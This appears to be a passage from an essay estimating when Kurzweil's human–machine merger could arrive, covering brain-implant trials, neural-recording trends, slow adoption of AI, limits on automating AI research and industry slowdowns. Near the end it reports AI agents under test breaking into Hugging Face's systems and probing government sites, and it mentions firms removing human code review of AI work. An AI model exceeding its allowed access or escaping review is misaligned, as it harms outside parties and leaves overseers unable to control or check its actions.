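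In early 2026, China's medical regulator gave the world's first commercial approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026). The approved system, from the Shanghai company Neuracle, restores some hand movement to people with spinal cord injuries. The approval came about 22 years after Nagle's operation.

### What the companies forecast

In May 2024 Neuralink hoped to implant ten more people by the end of the year if the FDA agreed, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reveals Its Brain Chip Has Run Into Some Problems*. It implanted two. On the last day of 2025 Musk posted that the company would start "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to almost entirely automated surgery, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. From January to late November it added roughly ten participants, about one a month.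 It may have made many more devices than it implanted, but anyone who read the post as a forecast of widespread use would have been disappointed.

Musk also expected an implant with three times the capability later in 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. The new pivotal trial still uses the N1, though Neuralink could test a successor separately.

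In the spring of 2026, Synchron began testing the second version of its brain implant, which replaces an external cable with a wireless connection. By November it had stopped recruiting because a cable inside the body, which carries signals from the implant to its electronics, didn't perform as expected. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that the company found no safety problem and has begun making the cable itself. An ordinary engineering fault has stopped a trial that must succeed before a pivotal study can start.

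These histories suggest that eight years is a reasonable length for a first cycle. Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first patient, and Paradromics took eleven to its first long-term implant. Synchron first implanted its device in 2019 and needed about seven years to start testing the next version. Later cycles may be shorter, because a company making its first device also has to hire people and build a laboratory, but three companies are too few to tell. After eight years of reporting on Neuralink, the journalist Ashlee Vance still declined in *The Merge* to say how fast brain implants would progress.

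Reaching most of humanity would take even longer. If the number of people with Neuralink implants started at thirty and doubled every year, it would pass a billion around 2051.

### What sets the floor

The operation takes little time. Synchron's surgeons needed a median of 20 minutes to place the implant in its American trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. But an implant is hard to replace, so each hardware mistake may require another operation or a new group of volunteers. Software is much easier to change. Within weeks of surgery on Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, some of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain. The company restored much of his control by rewriting the program that interprets his signals.

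Users also learn quickly, at least for simple tasks. Neuralink says that after a few minutes participants can move a cursor without thinking about their hands, and one exceeded 10 bits per second in his first week. Learning to use an extra layer of cortex might take far longer, but no one has had the chance to try.

Safety testing takes more time. Synchron followed six people for a year to check for serious harm to the brain or blood vessels. Paradromics got permission for its trial in November 2025, implanted its first participant seven months later and will follow her for six years, which is also the length of Neuralink's first trial. Companies begin the next stage before this follow-up ends. Neuralink, for example, got permission for its pivotal trial less than three years after Arbaugh's operation. But they need enough results to persuade a regulator and to know what to change. Seven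 months to find and prepare a participant, followed by a year of observation, would take up most of a two-year cycle.

Approval adds a further wait. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) notes that even a successful pivotal trial wouldn't automatically allow Neuralink to sell its implant. *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (AiSeek, 2026), a summary of other reports, says each participant will be followed for 24 months, although Neuralink's announcement gave no duration.

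All these trials are for people with severe disabilities, who have much to gain from a risky operation. A healthy person who wants a better memory has less to gain, so regulators would probably accept less risk and ask for longer trials. Kurzweil's merger requires devices for healthy people, so approving a device for people with ALS would complete only an early cycle.

### How fast recording from the brain improves

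We can also measure progress by the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, estimated from 56 studies that this number had doubled every 7.4 ± 0.4 years for five decades.

They also extrapolated the trend and expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within roughly fifteen years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, judges that this forecast largely held, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands. So this forecast, based on a slow exponential trend, came true roughly on time even though the technology goes into living brains.

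Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Ian Stevenson reduced his to 6 years, although his lab's website, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about 7. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fitted a curve on which the doubling time shortens over the years, and got a current value of 3.6 years. Stevenson then reanalysed the data and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions. The most recent estimates, from *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), cover recordings since 1990 and are 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, in which microscopes detect light from active neurons.

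Human implants have improved at a similar pace. BrainGate's implant had 96 electrodes in 2004 and Neuralink's had 1,024 in 2024, which is about 3.4 doublings in 20 years, or one every 5.9 years. The number of electrodes can differ from the number of neurons recorded, but the neurotechnologist Sumner Norman thinks one neuron per electrode is about right on average.

Suppose that a merger needs a million channels. From 1,024, that takes just under ten doublings:

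log₂(1,000,000/1,024) ≈ 9.9

| Doubling time | Years needed | A million channels in |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years: electrodes, Stevenson and Kording | 73 | About 2100 |
| 6 years: electrodes, Stevenson's update | 60 | 2086 |
| 5.2 years: electrodes, latest estimate | 52 | 2078 |
| 3.6 years: electrodes, xcorr's fit held constant | 36 | 2062 |
| 1.7 years: AI chip performance per dollar | 17 | 2043 |
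| 1.6 years: imaging, latest estimate | 16 | 2042 |

At the latest rates, electrode counts take about three times as long to double as the computation a dollar buys. By 2045, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much computation, while an implant would go from about 1,000 channels to about 13,000. If the acceleration xcorr describes continued, laboratories would record a million neurons by 2045, but xcorr warns that physical limits or new methods could move that projection far in either direction. The projection also assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking, as does Kurzweil's formula for computing.

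The imaging row seems to favor Kurzweil, and researchers have already imaged about a million neurons at once in mice. But this is a first demonstration in an animal, far from a product that a person could wear at work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how the experimenters hold the mouse's head still and image the surface of its brain through a microscope. They take only two images a second, which is too slow to catch individual nerve impulses, and in some experiments they replace the top of the skull with curved glass.

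These counts also hide differences in quality. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) cautions that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied. Most of the work only reads signals, while Kurzweil's merger also requires machines to send signals into the cortex.

Nobody has shown that a million is the right number. It would cover about one in 86,000 of the brain's neurons, and reaching all of them would take another 16 doublings, or 85 years at the latest rate for electrodes. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) says researchers are still orders of magnitude from recording a sizeable fraction of any mammal's brain. But a useful merger might need far fewer neurons, since many carry overlapping information. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that each doubling of channels improves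 predictions of neural activity by the same amount, so a thousandfold increase in channels, or about ten doublings, might bring only ten modest gains.

### Whether AI can speed it up

Kurzweil could reply that the old doubling times won't apply once machines do the engineering. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, AI and faster microscopes have already cut the cost of mapping a neuron's connections from about $16,500 in the first complete map of a worm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

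If each new implant had three times as many electrodes as the last, seven generations would take Neuralink from 1,024 electrodes to over two million. At 8 years per generation, this would take until 2082, close to the date we get from the latest doubling time. If AI removed all the design and analysis time but left 2 years of testing per generation, it would take 14 years, and a million channels would be possible by 2040.

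This effect is large and could make Kurzweil's date achievable. But it assumes that, starting today, AI can do six years of design work almost instantly, that each generation succeeds, and that two years of testing are enough. If AI instead halves the design time with each generation, starting from six years, seven generations take about 26 years and end around 2052. If one generation fails, as with Synchron's faulty cable, that adds at least two more years.

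AI would help more if it could replace human trials with simulations. That requires a brain model accurate enough to reveal harms not yet seen in any patient. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations have approached the size of the human brain, but with simplified neurons and far too little data to set their parameters. No one has simultaneously recorded every nerve impulse from more than 90% of any animal's neurons. A much more capable AI might overcome these limits after 2029, but a regulator would still want to compare the simulations' predictions with several years of results in people before trusting them.

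### Avoiding surgery

Kurzweil's nanobots are supposed to make surgery unnecessary. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, which is developing something similar, an interface based on nanoparticles that people would inhale through the nose.

If it works, such a device could spread much faster than an implant, because the number of surgeons wouldn't limit how many people could get one. Users might also find it easier to upgrade. But surgery accounts for only a small part of the minimum time. Particles that stay in the brain could cause harm that takes years to appear, so regulators would still require long follow-up. Devices that remain outside the head would need less safety testing, but existing ones can't pick out individual neurons. Surgery-free interfaces could therefore bring the merger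 forward, mainly by shortening the time from a working device to wide use.

### Whether a phone counts

Some people think the merger is already under way. An interview in Fortune (2013) describes tools such as Google as "brain extenders" that make us more intelligent and should count as part of who we are. The description of *Could We Someday Live Forever?*, a StarTalk podcast episode with Kurzweil, says it covers the merger of humans with machines "and how we are already doing it".

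This is partly right, because a person with a phone can answer questions that no one could answer from memory alone, and it makes little practical difference whether the answer comes through a brain implant or a screen. Without implants, the two-year minimum also no longer applies, because a company can release a better assistant within weeks and millions of people can use it the same day.

Counting phones as part of the merger changes its definition but, unlike faster design or inhaled particles, would not make the physical link arrive any sooner. Kurzweil himself has rejected that definition, telling TWiT, a technology podcast network, that "we're not going to carry around a separate part" and that the technology will go inside our brains. If phones count, the merger began decades before 2045, and that date can only mark a later stage, such as the point at which machines do most of our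 thinking. Kurzweil would then need to say how to measure that share before anyone could tell whether his forecast was early or late.

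## How work and research adapt to AI, and the delay this adds

People have to change how they work before AI makes much difference. Firms across the economy have to reorganise their work around it, and researchers inside AI companies have to get used to directing, checking and approving what AI systems do to build the next generation.

If firms adapt slowly to AI, the transformation of human life that Kurzweil expects by 2045 will come later. Good's intelligence explosion could happen before most firms adapt, because machines could design better machines inside a few companies. But slow human work inside those companies would delay it.

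Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forecasts AI's capabilities and its effect on jobs separately. In January 2026 he wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. But according to Fortune (2026), he expected it to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, because it would take time to spread.

### Why factories were slow to use electricity

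Electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920, almost forty years after Edison's Pearl Street station opened. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts running through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. When they switched to electricity, many owners at first kept the shafts and turned them with motors, which changed little about how the factory worked. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant, construct lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

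Owners needed new factories to get these gains, but their old ones were still profitable, so it often made sense to wait until those wore out. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new plants. In 1899 motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. David reports that the spread of motors statistically accounts for about half of the jump in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

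Electricity is a single case, which David chose because it resembled computers. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This lag covers only the time until a country first used the technology, so wide use took longer.

We can't simply add 45 years to a date for AI, because the average includes many poor countries and newer technologies spread faster than old ones. The result also depends on which date we use for AI's invention. The 45 years ended around 2000 if we count from the first AI programs in the mid-1950s, but end in 2067 if we count from ChatGPT's release in 2022.

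### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes their four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and norms change to fit them.

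"AI as Normal Technology" argues that developers learn much of what they need to know only once AI is built into products and people use them. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed staff with false alerts. If AI usually improves through this kind of experience, each round of invention has to wait for people to use the results of the previous one, and slow adoption would delay progress in AI as well as its economic effects.

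This is their main disagreement with scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI improves mostly inside one company. There is evidence for each side, depending on the skill. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after about three hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development and road trials. AI research resembles both cases. A machine can run a training experiment and measure the result without customers, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

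Second Thoughts also includes replies that people who expect faster change might make. AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor. Firms and countries that adopt AI early might also outcompete cautious ones and force them to follow. These replies are convincing for work that people already do on a computer, but weaker for medicine or aviation, where regulators can keep a product off the market even when buyers are eager for it.

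Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also depends partly on people continuing to supervise AI closely, which the two recommend. They think firms will want to do this because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. If firms decide that supervision costs more than the mistakes, change could come faster than forecast, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the technology.

### What firms do with AI now

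The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. These figures, published in August 2026, appear in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by early 2031. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from less than 5% of factory power to half, so AI seems to be spreading more than twice as fast.

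But the comparison overstates how much firms use AI, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI very little. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Large firms are further ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, which covers firms in many countries, 40% of those with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

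*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Factories were in a similar position around 1900, when many people had seen an electric motor but few owners had redesigned a plant around one.

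Slow adoption can still hold back AI research indirectly, because AI companies buy most of their chips with investors' money, and investors may provide less if they see little revenue.

### The part of research that stays human

Suppose AI speeds up most of the work in AI research but can't speed up the rest, because people still choose the problems and check the results. Let h be the share of the original time that this human work takes, and s the speed-up of everything else. Then

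overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If 20% of the work stays at human speed and the rest goes ten times faster, a project that took 100 days takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the machines finished their part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed fivefold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

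| Speed-up of the machines' part | 20% stays human | 5% stays human | 1% stays human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 20 | 100 |

Ten years of research at the old pace would therefore take at least two years if people still did a fifth of the work, and at least six months if they did a twentieth. Fitting it into one month, about the pace Vinge imagined, would require a 120-fold speed-up, so people could do no more than about 0.8% of the work.

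The formula assumes that people and machines take turns. If people check one result while machines work on the next, they reach the limit sooner, but with 20% human work the limit is still a fivefold speedup. A company can raise the limit by hiring more people, as long as the human work can be divided among them. A thousand small checks are easier to divide than one decision about what to study next.

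### Code review at a company that doubled its output

No outsider has measured the human share of work at an AI company, but there is good evidence from ordinary software development. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked his engineers to use AI to double their number of completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

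| Measure | Early level | Late level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The developers reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The company kept up mainly by letting changes bypass human reviewers, who also approved more of the changes they did review without comment.

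Developers didn't have to revert a larger share of changes than before, so code quality didn't suddenly collapse. But that figure wouldn't reflect faults that build up slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

AI also accounts for only part of the doubling. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, they estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. The gain was much smaller, and not statistically significant, in code from before 2022. They regard the results as an upper bound because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it.

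These results support the argument about human bottlenecks, but they also show how quickly a company can cut the human share of the work when its people fall behind. Programmers disagree about how far to reduce it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid human review of code. Other programmers insist that a person must stay accountable at every step. An AI company has a particular reason to be cautious, because a bad change could damage the systems it uses to train and monitor its next model.

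Review is only one step between writing code and having a product people use. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. If we treat these increases as a 2.8-fold speed-up of coding and a 1.3-fold speed-up of the whole job, the formula gives about 64% as the share of work that AI didn't speed up. This estimate is rough, because 180% is their highest estimate and some of the extra code may have had little value.

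### How much AI research machines already lead

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published measures of their own research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led each piece of work.

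The 26% is far below Claude's share of the programming. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude produced more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. If Claude did its 26% of the research instantly and the rest went at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because researchers also use Claude in the work they lead themselves, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

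OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028. The company gains from seeming close to that goal, as did the car executives who promised driverless taxis.

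Still, these figures are the best support for the main reply to the bottleneck argument, which is that the share of work done by humans is shrinking. If it falls from 20% to 5%, the limit on the overall speed-up rises from fivefold to twentyfold.

The last reductions in the human share of research work matter most. Cutting that share from 20% to 19% raises the maximum speedup from 5 times to about 5.3, whereas cutting it from 5% to 4% raises the maximum from 20 times to 25. So research could speed up modestly for years and then very quickly, and someone who extrapolated from the modest years would predict too late a date.

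Machines are getting better at judging what to try next, a skill that people who expect a lasting bottleneck often think will stay human. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers on half of a set of research decisions, and a model from April 2026 beat them on 64%. But making a single decision well is easier than running a research programme, where a bad choice may take months to show. The work that people still do may also be the hardest to automate, in which case going from 20% to 5% will take longer than the recent pace suggests.

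### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Even if machines did all the research, better machines may only just keep up if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would become a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of training computation stayed the same.

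In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI makes researchers better at finding algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (research gain from capability) × (capability gain from algorithms) > 1

The first factor compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. They set it at 1 because both have been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, and estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points, so the third factor is 6.5. The second factor must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

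Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' speed, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them four times as productive, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. At 15% per point, they would have become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high.

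An average over 16 points could hide a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. They believe the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is uncertain too. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than before. If effort grows ninefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the return to research falls to 0.5 and each point has to add about 31%.

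If the result is below the threshold, AI may still be improving quickly, but its progress can't keep speeding up without more researchers, more chips or both. Chips could become the next bottleneck even if machines replaced the researchers, because most new ideas in AI have to be tested on expensive computers.

The acceleration might also be narrow. Machines make the fastest progress on problems where they can check an answer easily, such as making a program run faster. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed, so this kind of progress can be fast at first and then stall. Or AI could rapidly get better at mathematics and programming while medicine and management changed slowly. That would not be the transformation of human life that Kurzweil expects, though some people would call it a singularity.

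### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies would avoid most of these delays if they could, but in 2026 they began to delay some of their own work. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of one type until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026).

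After further incidents, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also gave up its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

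Some people in the industry want to slow down more systematically. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Researchers would spend the time learning to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He didn't want to halt training, but proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

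At the end of November, Amodei published a second part with more specific delays. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

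In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each AI generation absurdly short. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level once it starts to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to what Amodei hopes to gain.

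The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. But a legal wait would matter more as research sped up. If each generation has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, a fixed limit on speed like the two-year minimum for testing brain implants.

How much a pause delays the first very powerful AI also depends on who joins it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the leader stops, the next company catches up within months. If all the American companies stop and the Chinese ones don't, the delay is at most about a year. A two-year delay would therefore require China to slow down as well, by agreement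 or for lack of chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much enthusiasm for a slowdown, since each fears it would favour the other. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

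Some in the industry object to the regulator more than to the delay. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He adds that new rules would protect large companies from newcomers, because large companies can afford the lawyers the rules require. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, so the industry as a whole has not stopped.

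Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, each year of delay means more people die of diseases that AI would have cured. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and competition from authoritarian states.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the risks justify a much longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that.

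A forecaster can estimate how likely people are to slow down, and for how long, without deciding who is right about the risks. Judging by 2026, companies acting alone delay their work by weeks or months, and a delay of several years would require an agreement between governments that are still competing.

These delays also overlap with the others. If a company has to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, but needs those 90 days anyway to check the model or install more chips, the rule adds no delay. Adding up separate estimates for human review, chip shortages and legal waits would therefore give a singularity date that is too late.
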